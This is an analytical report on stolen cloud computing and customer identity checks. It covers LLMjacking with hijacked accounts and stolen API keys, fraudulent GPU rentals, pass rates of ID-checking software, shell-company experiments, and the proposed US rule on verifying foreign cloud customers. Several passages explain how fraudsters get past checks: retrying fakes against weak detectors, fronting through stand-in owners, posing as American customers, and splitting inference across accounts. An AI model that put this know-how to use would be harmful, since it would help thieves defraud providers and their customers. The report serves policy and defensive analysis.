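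The thieves' software can use up a trial within minutes, before any employee could review the sign-up. A provider therefore has to score sign-ups automatically or make the trial smaller. Roberts reports that one Stripe client blocked fraudulent accounts and saw the share of potential customers who became paying ones rise from one in 25 to one in three. If the number of paying customers stayed the same, the client had blocked about 88% of its sign-ups, so fraudsters must have far outnumbered honest customers at that company. Stripe sells the fraud-blocking software and presumably chose a favorable example.

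### Hijacked accounts and stolen keys

Hijackers never go through a sign-up, so even a perfect identity check on new customers would make no difference to them.

Criminals increasingly use hijacked accounts to run large language models (LLMs) at the victim's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by the Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, covers several cases from 2026 in finance, retail, technology and transportation. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone revoked the access. By comparison, Ho's AWS spending averaged about $57,000 a day over three months. In several incidents, the attackers used AI services that the victim had never switched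 on, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

Much of this access goes to paying customers. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Jet Night, an underground service, sells supposedly unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One attacker who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Covering that bill would take almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions at Jet Night's price. Google's researchers conclude that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

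Some victims accidentally publish their keys in shared code. Others fall for fake websites, one of which collected active login sessions that let the attackers in without a password or a second login step. Customers can also lose keys through a supplier's mistake. In a breach reported in November 2026, attackers exploited an unknown flaw at the hosting company Railway to steal its customers' AI keys and cloud credentials. The breach led to about $740,000 of unauthorized AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into three kinds of software that companies use to run AI, and found that the attackers wanted both credentials and computing power.

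Former employees can also hijack accounts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Joshua Armbrust resigned from the payment company Digital River in February 2020 and mined cryptocurrency on its accounts from that December until May 2021. He later pleaded guilty. The company could have prevented this by revoking his access when he left.

The useful controls limit what a stolen login can do and for how long. A key that expires after an hour won't work for someone who finds it in old code a month later, while a permanent key works until somebody revokes it. Customers can also restrict a key to one model or service, so a thief who steals a chatbot's key can't use it to start GPU machines. Google's researchers recommend restricted keys, spending caps, quotas for each model, and login methods that a fake website can't capture.

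Alerts are weaker than caps because someone has to read them. At $100,000 a day, a thief spends about $4,200 an hour. If an alert goes out in the evening and an employee sees it 12 hours later, the company has lost $50,000. A hard cap of $5,000 a day would stop the same thief after 72 minutes. But a cap can also shut down a company's own product on a busy day, and many companies may prefer the risk of theft.

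A cap also has to cover the whole account. One attacker in Google's report repeatedly created and deleted service accounts, the logins that software uses, while watching the victim's bill. Limits on each login would have done little to stop this attacker.

Customers control most of these settings, and a company that has never used AI services is unlikely to have capped its spending on them. Providers could solve this by setting the quota for every expensive service to zero until an administrator requests the service, as AWS does with GPU machines on new accounts. Google's researchers advise companies to treat any unauthorized activation of AI models as a critical incident, but a default quota of zero would also protect companies unaware of that advice.

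### GPUs stolen for AI work

No publicly recorded case from 2025 or 2026 seems to involve someone using stolen payment details to rent GPUs for AI training. In the closest case, in November 2025, an attacker used stolen credentials to break into a company's AWS account. According to the security company Sysdig, the attacker found the credentials in publicly accessible storage and gained extensive privileges in less than ten minutes, apparently with an LLM's help. The attacker then ran AI models on the account and launched GPU machines for model training.

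The attacker tried five times to start a P5, the AWS server type with eight H100s, according to SecurityBuzz's *Eight Minutes to Admin*. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) adds that they had named it "stevan-gpu-monster." The attempts may have failed because of a quota or because AWS had no free machines. The attacker then started an older server, which costs about $32.77 an hour, or $786 a day, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, and installed standard machine-learning software on it.

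That server has eight A100s, the generation before the H100. At 40% of their top speed, they together perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need almost 32 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The attacker could have adapted a small model or run an existing one, but couldn't have trained a large model from scratch.

### What the public record leaves out

Only detected thefts are prosecuted, and Ho and Parks were easy to notice because they left very large bills unpaid. A provider that writes off a smaller loss has little reason to tell anyone. Providers don't publish their fraud losses, so outsiders can't tell whether $5 million thefts are rare or just rarely reach court. Failed attempts leave even less evidence. The $21 that Ho obtained under a second name is known only because prosecutors were already pursuing him for the $5 million.

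The figures on hijacking have a different bias. Google reports on cases serious enough for a company to call in investigators, and the $100,000 days and $1 million bills are the worst of those. Google also sells cloud security, but its figures come from specific incidents and are more reliable than a general estimate of losses. The amounts in all these cases are largely what the provider would have billed, which can be well above what it cost to supply the computing.

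The two prosecutions also concern old schemes. Ho's ended in 2018 and Parks's in 2021, before GPUs became scarce, and providers may have tightened their limits since. Both men mined ether, which stopped relying on mining in 2022, and Google expects criminals to favor LLMjacking over mining from now on. Someone running a similar scheme today would probably want AI models or the chips to run them.

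### How much AI work $5 million would buy

At $3 per H100-hour, $5 million buys 1.67 million GPU-hours. At 40% of the chip's top speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this comes to:

1.67 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a fortieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold lawmakers have used to single out the largest AI models. A thief would have to steal more than $200 million of computing to reach it. The table applies the same conversion to the recorded cases. It shows what each sum would buy today, since Ho and Parks used older chips and LLMjackers mostly run up charges for tokens instead of GPU-hours.

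| Theft | Value | H100-hours at $3 | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | $5.4 million | 1.8 million | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Parks | $3.5 million | 1.2 million | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest hijacking bills (Muncaster) | $1 million | 330,000 | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Railway customers' keys (TechRadar) | $740,000 | 250,000 | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| One day of hijacking at $100,000 | $100,000 | 33,000 | 4.8 × 10²² |
| One PurpleUrchin account owing $190 (Unit 42) | $190 | 63 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |

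Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text, so 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough in principle to train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.7 trillion tokens. To do this in three months, about as long as Ho used AWS, a thief would need some 750 H100s running continuously. That is more than the largest AWS Capacity Block holds, and most other providers would send a customer who wanted that many to their sales team.

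Spreading the work over many small accounts would avoid the sales team but make the GPUs much less useful for training. GPUs that train one model together have to combine their results after every step. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, they exchange about 140 gigabytes each time. Servers built for training have links of around 3,200 gigabits a second and can send that much in under half a second. Over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, the same exchange takes about 19 minutes, while the GPUs mostly sit idle. Some training methods exchange results much less often, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

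Memory is another obstacle. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for this model, while eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes. The thief would therefore need several servers with fast connections between them just to start. Each time a provider closed one of the accounts, the run would stop, and the thief would lose any unsaved work and have to find replacement machines, which is hard when GPUs are sold out.

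Running a finished model is far easier to divide among accounts than training one. The same model needs only 140 gigabytes when it isn't being trained, so it fits on a single eight-GPU server, and each server can answer requests without contacting the others. If each account holds one server, a provider that closes an account stops only that server. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so eight H100s could in theory generate nearly 23,000 tokens a second. Even at a tenth of that speed, they would produce about 590 million tokens in 72 hours and cost the provider $1,728. Thieves can do this only with models that developers have released for download. To use the leading closed models, they need a hijacked account or a fraudulent trial, which is why services like Jet Night have customers.

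## Verifying who the customer is

A customer who wants hundreds of connected GPUs usually has to deal with a sales team, which has time to ask for identity documents and company records as well as a payment method. Banks have had to ask for such documents for decades, so most evidence on how well these checks work comes from banks and from agents who set up companies. The checks can fail if the seller accepts a false identity, the buyer uses a real person's stolen or borrowed identity, or the customer is a real company whose owner stays hidden.

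### Checking a person

A check on a person usually starts with a photo of a passport or driver's license. Software compares the layout and security features with those of a genuine document and looks for signs of editing. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), an industry standard, covers both genuine documents that somebody has altered and counterfeits. Most passports also contain a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed. A phone can read the chip, and a forger can't produce the signature, so the signed data is much stronger evidence than a photo. Ordinary US driver's licenses have no such chip.

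A genuine document proves only that a government issued it to somebody. To connect it to the applicant, the seller asks for a selfie or short video and compares the face with the photo on the document. Software also tests whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photo, a mask or a recording. An applicant who passes was probably present and looks like the person on the document, but may still be buying for someone else.

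In a database match, the seller compares the applicant's name, date of birth, address and ID number with records from sources such as credit bureaus. A match shows that a person with those details exists, but not that the applicant is that person, so a thief with a complete set of stolen details will pass. Honest people who have just moved or have never borrowed money may fail.

Many mismatches are innocent, since people marry, move and spell their names in more than one alphabet. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) lists signs that should make a bank look more closely, such as a photo that doesn't fit the date of birth, or two documents that disagree. A reviewer can then search the web for the photo, which sometimes turns up in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. The reviewer can also ask the applicant to join a video call, where repeated technical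 problems or a request to switch to another channel are further reasons for doubt. US banks must have a procedure for cases where they cannot form a reasonable belief that they know who the customer is. The Commerce Department's proposed rule on cloud customers would apply much the same standard.

### Checking a company

An entry in a government register shows that a company exists, when it was founded and where its official address is, but this is weak evidence that the business is honest. Setting up a shell company, which has no real business of its own, takes hours or days and costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, according to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). That cost is trivial for a buyer who can pay $2.1 million for a month of 1,000 H100s.

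The reviewer can also compare the directors on the application with those in the register, and check that the person placing the order has authority to do so. If the directors differ, the company may only have been slow to report a change, which an up-to-date filing can confirm. Very young companies are harder to judge, because one that is three weeks old and wants $2 million of GPUs may be a front, but a newly funded AI startup looks the same on paper. The reviewer can ask where the money came from, and Egan and Heim suggest treating an unclear source of funding as a reason to report the customer to the government or refuse service.

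Identifying the beneficial owners takes more work because one company can own another. Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. In FinCEN's example, two companies own the customer. Allan holds 30% through the first, and Betty holds 20% through the first and 16⅔% through the second, for a total of 36⅔%. The bank must identify both of them, but not Carl or Diane, who hold 16⅔% each. If five people each owned 20%, the bank would have to identify only the person who runs the company.

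The seller then compares all these names with government lists. The main US ones are the Treasury's list of people and organizations whose property it has blocked, and the Commerce Department's Entity List of organizations that face export restrictions. Common names produce many false matches, which a reviewer can usually resolve with a date of birth and nationality. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect both, along with home addresses and ID numbers, for owners and key staff. But finding no match means little if the seller has the wrong names, and a new company is unlikely to be on any list.

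Finally, the reviewer can contact the company through a channel that the applicant didn't supply, such as the phone number on the company's long-established website, and ask whether it placed the order. This is a good defense against people who impersonate real companies. In Ho's case, a call to Riot Games' main number might have uncovered the fraud earlier than AWS's emails did. Calling doesn't help against a front company, which will confirm its own order.

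### Forged and AI-generated documents

Forged documents are cheap and easy to buy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* describes a website that generated at least 10,000 images of fake IDs between 2021 and 2024, including driver's licenses for all 50 US states and passports for about 56 other countries. Some images looked like scans and others like photos of a document lying on a table. Customers could buy up to 1,000 at once. The site's operator, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, or at most about $120 per document. In a separate case, US authorities seized three online marketplaces that had allegedly sold fake IDs to more than 1,400 people, according to Biometric Update's *US, Bangladesh authorities shut down online network of fake ID shops*.

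Banks began reporting more suspected AI-generated documents in 2023, and FinCEN found that criminals had used such documents to open accounts. FinCEN's warning doesn't include the number of attempts that banks stopped, so it doesn't show how often the documents work.

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested how well commercial software detects fake IDs. In the first test, 12 systems examined 1,000 real state IDs and 1,000 fakes, and the results varied by state and by the phone used to take the picture. The department recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. In a 2025 test with IDs from Maryland and California and fakes from a government laboratory, five of seven systems accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many real documents, according to Biometric Update's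 *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Microblink, which sells document-checking software, was the only company to keep every error rate below 10%, and published its own results in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*.

The last column of the table shows how many fakes someone would have to submit to have a 50% chance of at least one passing, assuming every attempt is equally likely to pass.

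| System | Fakes accepted | Real IDs rejected | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 79 |
| System 5 (Biometric Update) | 13.8% | 0.6% | 5 |
| System 4 (Biometric Update) | Over 10% | Over 97% | 7 or fewer |

Real attempts aren't independent, because software that catches one forgery will probably catch a similar one. Still, even a good system needs a limit on retries, because a seller who allows unlimited retries loses much of the benefit of buying better software. The fakes may also have been better than those an ordinary fraudster can buy, so error rates in everyday use could be lower.

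Face-checking software did better. Ten of 16 systems matched selfies to documents well enough to meet the test's minimum standards, and five met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Systems varied widely in how well they detected live faces, but the best of 18 accepted none of the fake ones, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Tests of this kind cover fakes that somebody holds up to a camera, but not software that replaces the camera's picture with a prepared video, which FinCEN also warns about.

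### An experiment with anonymous companies

Company-formation agents create and sell companies, and under international standards they should find out who will own them. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers in 2010–11 and again in 2020–21 to test whether agents do this.

For the first round, the researchers searched the web for agents worldwide, since no official list exists, and found 3,773, of which 1,785 were in the United States. They invented 21 consultants, each with a common male name from his supposed home country. The consultants asked by email for a company that would limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. They also asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. If an agent didn't reply within about a week, or replied without mentioning documents, the researchers wrote again. They approached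 most agents twice, at least three months apart to avoid raising suspicion.

The researchers randomly varied the consultants' nationality and parts of the text to make some customers look much riskier than others. The riskier customers in the original paper, *Global Shell Games*, included would-be money launderers, corrupt officials and terrorist financiers. Agents complied with the standard if they asked for a certified copy of a photo ID, partly complied if they accepted an uncertified copy, and failed if they offered a company without requiring any ID.

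The 7,146 approaches produced 2,781 replies. Agents refused in 747 of these, asked for ID in 1,418, and were willing to form a company without ID in 616, or 22% of replies. A customer who wanted an untraceable company would therefore have had to write to about 12 agents on average. The table gives Findley and colleagues' published shares of all approaches for both rounds. These shares don't add up to exactly 100%.

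| Agent's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified ID required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified ID required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No ID required | 8.7% | 10% |

Agents in wealthy countries checked identity less reliably than those in offshore financial centers, despite the offshore centers' reputation. In the first round, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents offshore to get an anonymous company, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Of the 660 American agents who replied, 274 (42%) required no ID. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues), a journal article on the experiment, also found OECD agents significantly less compliant than those in developing countries.

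Identity rules may still help despite these results. Many countries didn't regulate company-formation agents at all, so an agent who asked for no identification may have broken an international standard without breaking any national law. Offshore centers had tightened their laws under pressure from larger countries, and their agents were stricter. In 2010, agents tended to comply more in countries with better rules on paper, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance.

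The second round is more discouraging because agents were no stricter after another decade of reform. The drop from about 12 approaches to 10 is too small to mean much, especially since the researchers used a different and larger list of agents. The fall in demands for certified ID is more striking. The experiment could overstate how easy it was to buy a company, because the researchers only collected offers, and agents may have asked for more before completing a sale.

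Company-formation agents also refused obviously suspicious customers about as often as ordinary ones. Banks have much clearer legal duties than these agents, but ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that when the same researchers approached banks and other financial firms, they too continued to accept customers with a high risk of financial crime.

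This problem also affects GPU sellers. A corporate customer asked for proof of incorporation may provide a genuine certificate even if the agent who set up the company never knew who owned it.

### What penalties changed at banks

The Bank of Boston's fine in 1985 was small, so reports probably jumped afterwards more because banks realized that regulators were serious than because of the amount. But these were reports of large cash transactions, and regulators can count missing reports far more easily than they can judge whether a bank knows its customers. The later record is less encouraging. Findley and colleagues note that money-laundering or related scandals have at some time affected every member of the Wolfsberg Group, an association of major international banks. In 2021 the president of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards, complained that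 most banks and supervisors took a "tick-box approach," making sure that forms were complete without considering the risks. In 2019 its executive secretary, David Lewis, had described a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks. He presumably meant that no country was meeting the standard, since banks do turn some criminals away.

Penalties would probably have a similar effect on providers of computing power. A provider that risks a fine will collect passports and ownership forms from large customers, including profitable ones it would rather not question, but it has less reason to investigate a form that looks complete. Congress tried to improve compliance in 2022 by offering larger rewards to whistleblowers. These may be more useful than penalties against this kind of failure, because employees know when their employer accepts answers that nobody believes.

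### The US register of company owners

Proposals for checks on cloud customers once relied partly on a government register. When Egan and Heim published theirs in 2023, companies were due to start reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN in January 2024.

FinCEN's register of company owners now covers almost no companies. Congress ordered it in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and about 32 million companies had to report, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. After courts temporarily blocked the requirement, the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies in March 2025. An interim rule that month left only about 20,000 foreign companies subject to it. FinCEN made the change permanent on August 11, 2026, and announced that it would delete the information it already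 held on Americans. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the Treasury says the decision gives relief to millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. Compliance experts consider the requirement "essentially dead" for American firms, according to Randall (2026).

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to restore beneficial ownership reporting and stop FinCEN from deleting records. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN has exempted nearly every company Congress meant to cover, and that investigators could lose useful evidence. The exemption stands while the case continues, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting the records.

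Only foreign companies that have registered to do business in a US state still report to the register, and they report only their foreign owners. A foreign buyer who sets up an American company doesn't have to report, because all domestic companies are exempt, whoever owns them. A foreign company that rents GPUs over the internet without registering in any state doesn't have to report either. These are the two kinds of front company that a cloud provider would most want to look up.

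Even a complete register could contain false information. When Findley and colleagues examined Britain's public register, owners didn't have to prove what they declared, and one entry named a Mr Jesus Christ whose country of residence was Heaven. An unverified register can still help, because a provider can question a customer who has told the government something different, and because lying to a government is usually an offense.

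Banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners, but less often than before. Since February 2026, they have had to identify a company's owners only when it opens its first account, and again later only if they have reason to doubt the information or their own risk procedures call for a new check. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) describes a November proposal that would make this change permanent, specify what banks must collect about each owner, and state explicitly that they can ask for more.

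Banks also don't have to investigate what they are told about a customer's owners. The person opening the account, who may not be an owner, tells the bank who the owners are. According to FinCEN, the bank can rely on this answer unless it knows something that casts doubt on it, and can verify the named owners' identities from photocopies of their IDs. A GPU provider that followed the same procedure would therefore rely mostly on what the customer told it.

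### Why better document checks help mainly against forgery

Better software for checking identity documents makes it harder to use an invented identity. A system that accepts 1% of fakes instead of 14% stops most of the forgeries that would otherwise get through, and reading a passport's chip stops nearly all of them. A seller can also require customers to show the original physical document on camera, which rules out images that exist only on a computer.

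If the identity is real, there may be no forgery to find. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* describes how Oleksandr Didenko stole the identities of American citizens and sold them to North Korean IT workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. He received a 60-month sentence. A database match would have found nothing wrong, because the names and numbers belonged to real people. A live face match is more useful here, because the thief has to resemble the victim or trick the software. It doesn't help when someone has agreed to lend their identity, because they can show their own passport and pass the face match themselves.

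When a front company applies, its certificate, its director and the director's passport may all be genuine, but its claim about who will control the GPUs is false. A passport scan can't test that claim, so the seller has to examine other evidence, such as where the money comes from, whether the company has any employees or products, and what it does with the machines. FinCEN forbids companies to name stand-ins as their owners, but a bank that relies on the customer's answer may not discover that the customer has named one.

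Document checks are least useful against well-funded organizations, the customers who worry governments most. Such an organization can pay somebody with a clean record to sign on its behalf, whereas a card thief may have to forge an ID.

### What imperfect checks can still do

Even an identity check that fraudsters can defeat may make fraud unprofitable. One of PurpleUrchin's largest known unpaid balances was for $190 of computing, which would have yielded only about $53 of cryptocurrency at the rate Parks converted one into the other. Buying a forged ID and getting past a face check for every account could easily have used up that profit. This doesn't apply to large frauds. Ho and Parks each obtained several million dollars of computing, so the price of a fake passport would not have deterred them.

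An identity check also limits how often a banned customer can come back, as Parks repeatedly did. A provider that keeps customers' ID numbers and, where the law allows, their face images can compare each new applicant with everyone it has banned. A banned customer then needs another document and another person's face, which are much harder to get every week than a new email address. Providers don't routinely share these records, so someone banned by one provider can often move to another.

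The records are useful even when the first check fails. According to FinCEN, banks often discover AI-generated IDs by rechecking the documents from an account's opening, usually after something else about the account has looked suspicious. They can do this only if they kept the documents. The records also help investigators, because a false passport may carry a real photo of the fraudster, and a stand-in director is a real person whom the police can question, at least if the director lives in a country that cooperates.

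Identity checks delay honest customers and wrongly reject some of them. Even Microblink's software rejected 3.15% of genuine IDs, so a provider that used it on 10,000 honest applicants would wrongly reject 315. Reviewing those cases by hand would take more than 52 hours at ten minutes each. The burden is small for customers who sign contracts worth millions of dollars, but harder to justify for a student who wants one GPU for an afternoon.

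## The proposed US rule on identifying foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those who want only a free trial. Commerce has not finished the rule, so providers can still decide how much to ask customers about who they are. If the rule took effect, foreign customers would have to pass an identity check before renting even one GPU, while most Americans would not, so its success would depend on how well providers can tell foreign customers from American ones.

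### From hacking to AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. The order concerned hacking, not AI. According to the Department of Commerce, foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets, then destroying the evidence and moving to other servers before investigators could trace them. The order required Commerce to make providers verify foreign customers and keep records on them. It also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts from countries or people linked to hacking.

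The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. This helps explain why Commerce proposed checks only on foreign customers, even though Americans also commit fraud.

In September 2021 Commerce asked the industry how to write the rule, including whether providers could check foreign customers without, in practice, having to check everyone. It received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported identity checks on all new customers, but most worried about the cost, and some wanted providers to be free to check risky customers more closely.

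In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which added AI to the plan. It directed the Department of Commerce to make providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with hacking. It also extended identity checks to people who rent American computing power through foreign resellers. Commerce proposed a rule covering both orders on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29.

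Trump revoked the AI order on January 20, 2025, but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce can therefore still require providers to verify foreign customers, keep records and restrict accounts linked to hacking. The revocation removed the legal basis for the duty to report AI training and for most of the duties concerning foreign resellers. Commerce might be able to keep a narrower version of the reseller duties, because the 2021 order also covers foreigners who rent from another customer. A president could restore the rest with a new order.

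The rule appears to be still pending in December 2026, neither finalized nor formally withdrawn. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, from the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, records no event after the comment period ended in April 2024. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three leading actions for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued the proposal. These actions concern AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. The list covers only the most important actions, so the rule's absence suggests low priority but doesn't prove that Commerce has abandoned it. A separate BIS export rule from November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes some data centers examine who owns their customers.

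### What providers would have to do

The proposal covers any American person or company that rents out or resells computing power. The Department of Commerce defined the service broadly, to include free trials, virtual machines, whole servers and the networks that store copies of websites close to their visitors. It set no minimum purchase, so a small GPU cloud would have the same basic duties as AWS. An American provider's foreign subsidiary would not count as a US provider, but it might count as a foreign reseller if it resells its parent's machines.

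Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, and the locations from which the customer will use the service. It would also have to record the IP addresses the customer connects from, with the date and time of each connection. Commerce left out national ID numbers because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. Providers already get much of this information at sign-up, so the larger change would be having to verify the customer's identity.

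Commerce would let providers verify customers with documents, other methods such as a database match, or both. Whatever the method, the provider would have to be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. This flexibility keeps costs down, but two providers could both comply even if one were much easier to fool.

Each provider would also need written procedures for customers it cannot verify. These would set out when to refuse an account, when to allow limited or closely monitored use, and when to close an existing account. They would also have to provide some form of redress for honest customers who fail the check and for victims of identity theft.

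For a corporate customer, the provider would have to identify the beneficial owners, again defined by 25% ownership or substantial control. Customers would have to tell the provider when they add a beneficial owner. The rule would also cover an American company with a foreign beneficial owner. The provider would depend heavily on customers to name their owners correctly. Commerce had not settled what "substantial control" should mean and asked for comments on it.

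Foreign resellers would need identity programs that met the same standard. American providers would have to collect information about these programs, report on them to Commerce every year, and hand over a reseller's written program within ten days of a request. If a provider learned that a reseller was not checking its customers and had not fixed the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. These duties would cover customers the American provider never deals with, but they are among the parts of the rule that the 2025 revocation put in doubt.

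Providers would have to keep their records for at least two years after an account closes or the customer last uses it, which is short for fraud cases. Parks's scheme ended in August 2021 and authorities arrested him in April 2024, so a provider could have deleted its records eight months before the arrest. Investigators usually request records well before an arrest, but only if somebody has reported the crime. The rule would not have covered Parks anyway, because he is American.

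A provider could avoid the identity program by persuading Commerce that it had a good program against abuse. Such a provider would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity and complaints from victims of identity theft. It could respond by contacting the customer, resetting passwords, accepting only trusted payment methods or closing the account. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with investigators and shared data on abuse with other providers.

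This exemption might protect against theft better than the identity program. A provider that watches for unusual activity can notice a hijacked account even though its owner already passed every identity check. But Commerce defined the abuse it was concerned about as attempts to compromise computers, networks or data. That definition covers breaking into a customer's account, but it may not cover renting GPUs with a stolen card to run a chatbot.

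The "special measures" in the 2021 order would let the Secretary ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by people in a country with many hackers who use American servers. Each measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it, and providers would have 180 days to comply. The measures could keep a known hacking group or a careless reseller out of the American market, but they are too slow to interrupt a theft such as Ho's fraud at AWS, which lasted about three months.

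Under the AI reporting duty, a provider would have 15 days to tell Commerce about a foreign customer's training of a large model that could aid hacking. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the steps taken to protect the finished model from theft. Commerce planned to define later which models the duty covered, possibly by the amount of computing used. A provider would have to report if it knew about the training or was aware of a high probability of it, so it could not avoid the duty by deliberately not asking.

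A provider that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was higher. Willful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Deciding who is foreign

The Department of Commerce defines a US person as any US citizen, lawful permanent resident, organization formed under US law, or person physically in the United States, and treats everyone else as foreign. Providers cannot reliably tell from a sign-up form whether a customer is foreign. An American card, phone number and IP address all suggest an American customer, but a foreigner can obtain all three, and an American living in Berlin may have none.

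Commerce was inconsistent about how thoroughly providers must check their customers. In the introduction to the proposed rule, it wrote that providers would collect basic information from all applicants but verify only the foreign ones. But the text of the rule would require providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claims to be American. That is hard to do without some kind of identity check, so the answer to Commerce's 2021 question is probably that providers can't check foreigners properly without checking everyone.

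Commerce estimated that checking a customer takes about 20 minutes and costs $39 in staff time. If 100,000 people apply for accounts and 70,000 say they are American, checking only the other 30,000 would cost $1.17 million, but a foreign hacker could avoid the check by claiming to be American. Checking all 100,000 would cost $3.9 million and subject the 70,000 to a rule meant for foreign customers. Banks don't have this problem because they must identify all their customers.

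#### A thief with an American's card

A thief abroad who signs up with an American's name, address and card is legally a foreign customer but appears American to the provider. If the provider relies on a database match, the stolen details will match and it will treat the account as exempt. Ho did much the same when he registered with AWS as the co-founder of an American company. The rule would have helped only if AWS had tested whether the applicant was that person, and Commerce did not propose to require a live face check for anyone.

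The rule would not cover a thief in the United States, because anyone located there counts as a US person. The provider would have no duty under the rule to verify the thief's identity, though it might still refuse the account for its own reasons. The rule also would not cover a hijacker who enters an American company's account, because the account still belongs to a US person.

#### A foreign company with a hidden owner

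A company registered abroad would face the full check. Suppose it wants 1,000 GPUs and names a local lawyer as its owner, but someone else supplies the money and gives the orders. The provider will approve the company if it checks only the documents, because they are all genuine. It might refuse if it asks why a lawyer with no technical staff needs $2 million of computing a month, and the "reasonable belief" standard gives it grounds to do so.

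Even if the provider approves the company, it will have a record of the lawyer's name, the source of the payments and the addresses from which people used the machines. Investigators could question the lawyer and trace the payments. This is useful, but it comes after the customer has used the GPUs.

The hidden owner could also form an American company and name an American as its owner. The provider would see no foreign owners and treat the company as exempt, so a foreign buyer who lied could face fewer checks than an honest foreign company. FinCEN's register no longer covers American companies, so the provider would have no federal record to compare with the customer's answer.

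#### A student who wants one GPU

A Brazilian student at a university in Boston would be a US person while living there, even without US citizenship or a green card. The same student at home in São Paulo would be a foreign customer and would have to pass an identity check before renting anything. The student's status could therefore change with each move, even if the provider stayed the same. If the university rented the GPU, it would be the customer, and the student might not have to prove their identity.

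Renting one H100 for four hours at $3 an hour costs about $12, less than a third of the $39 that Commerce expected each identity check to cost. Software can run the check for much less than an employee, but a provider might still decide that serving foreign students is not worthwhile. One such account poses little risk, and a quota would usually limit that risk for less.

### Costs and objections

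The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies resell cloud services. It assumed 25 affected providers for the lower figure and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the higher one, although it thought most of them probably don't sell cloud services.

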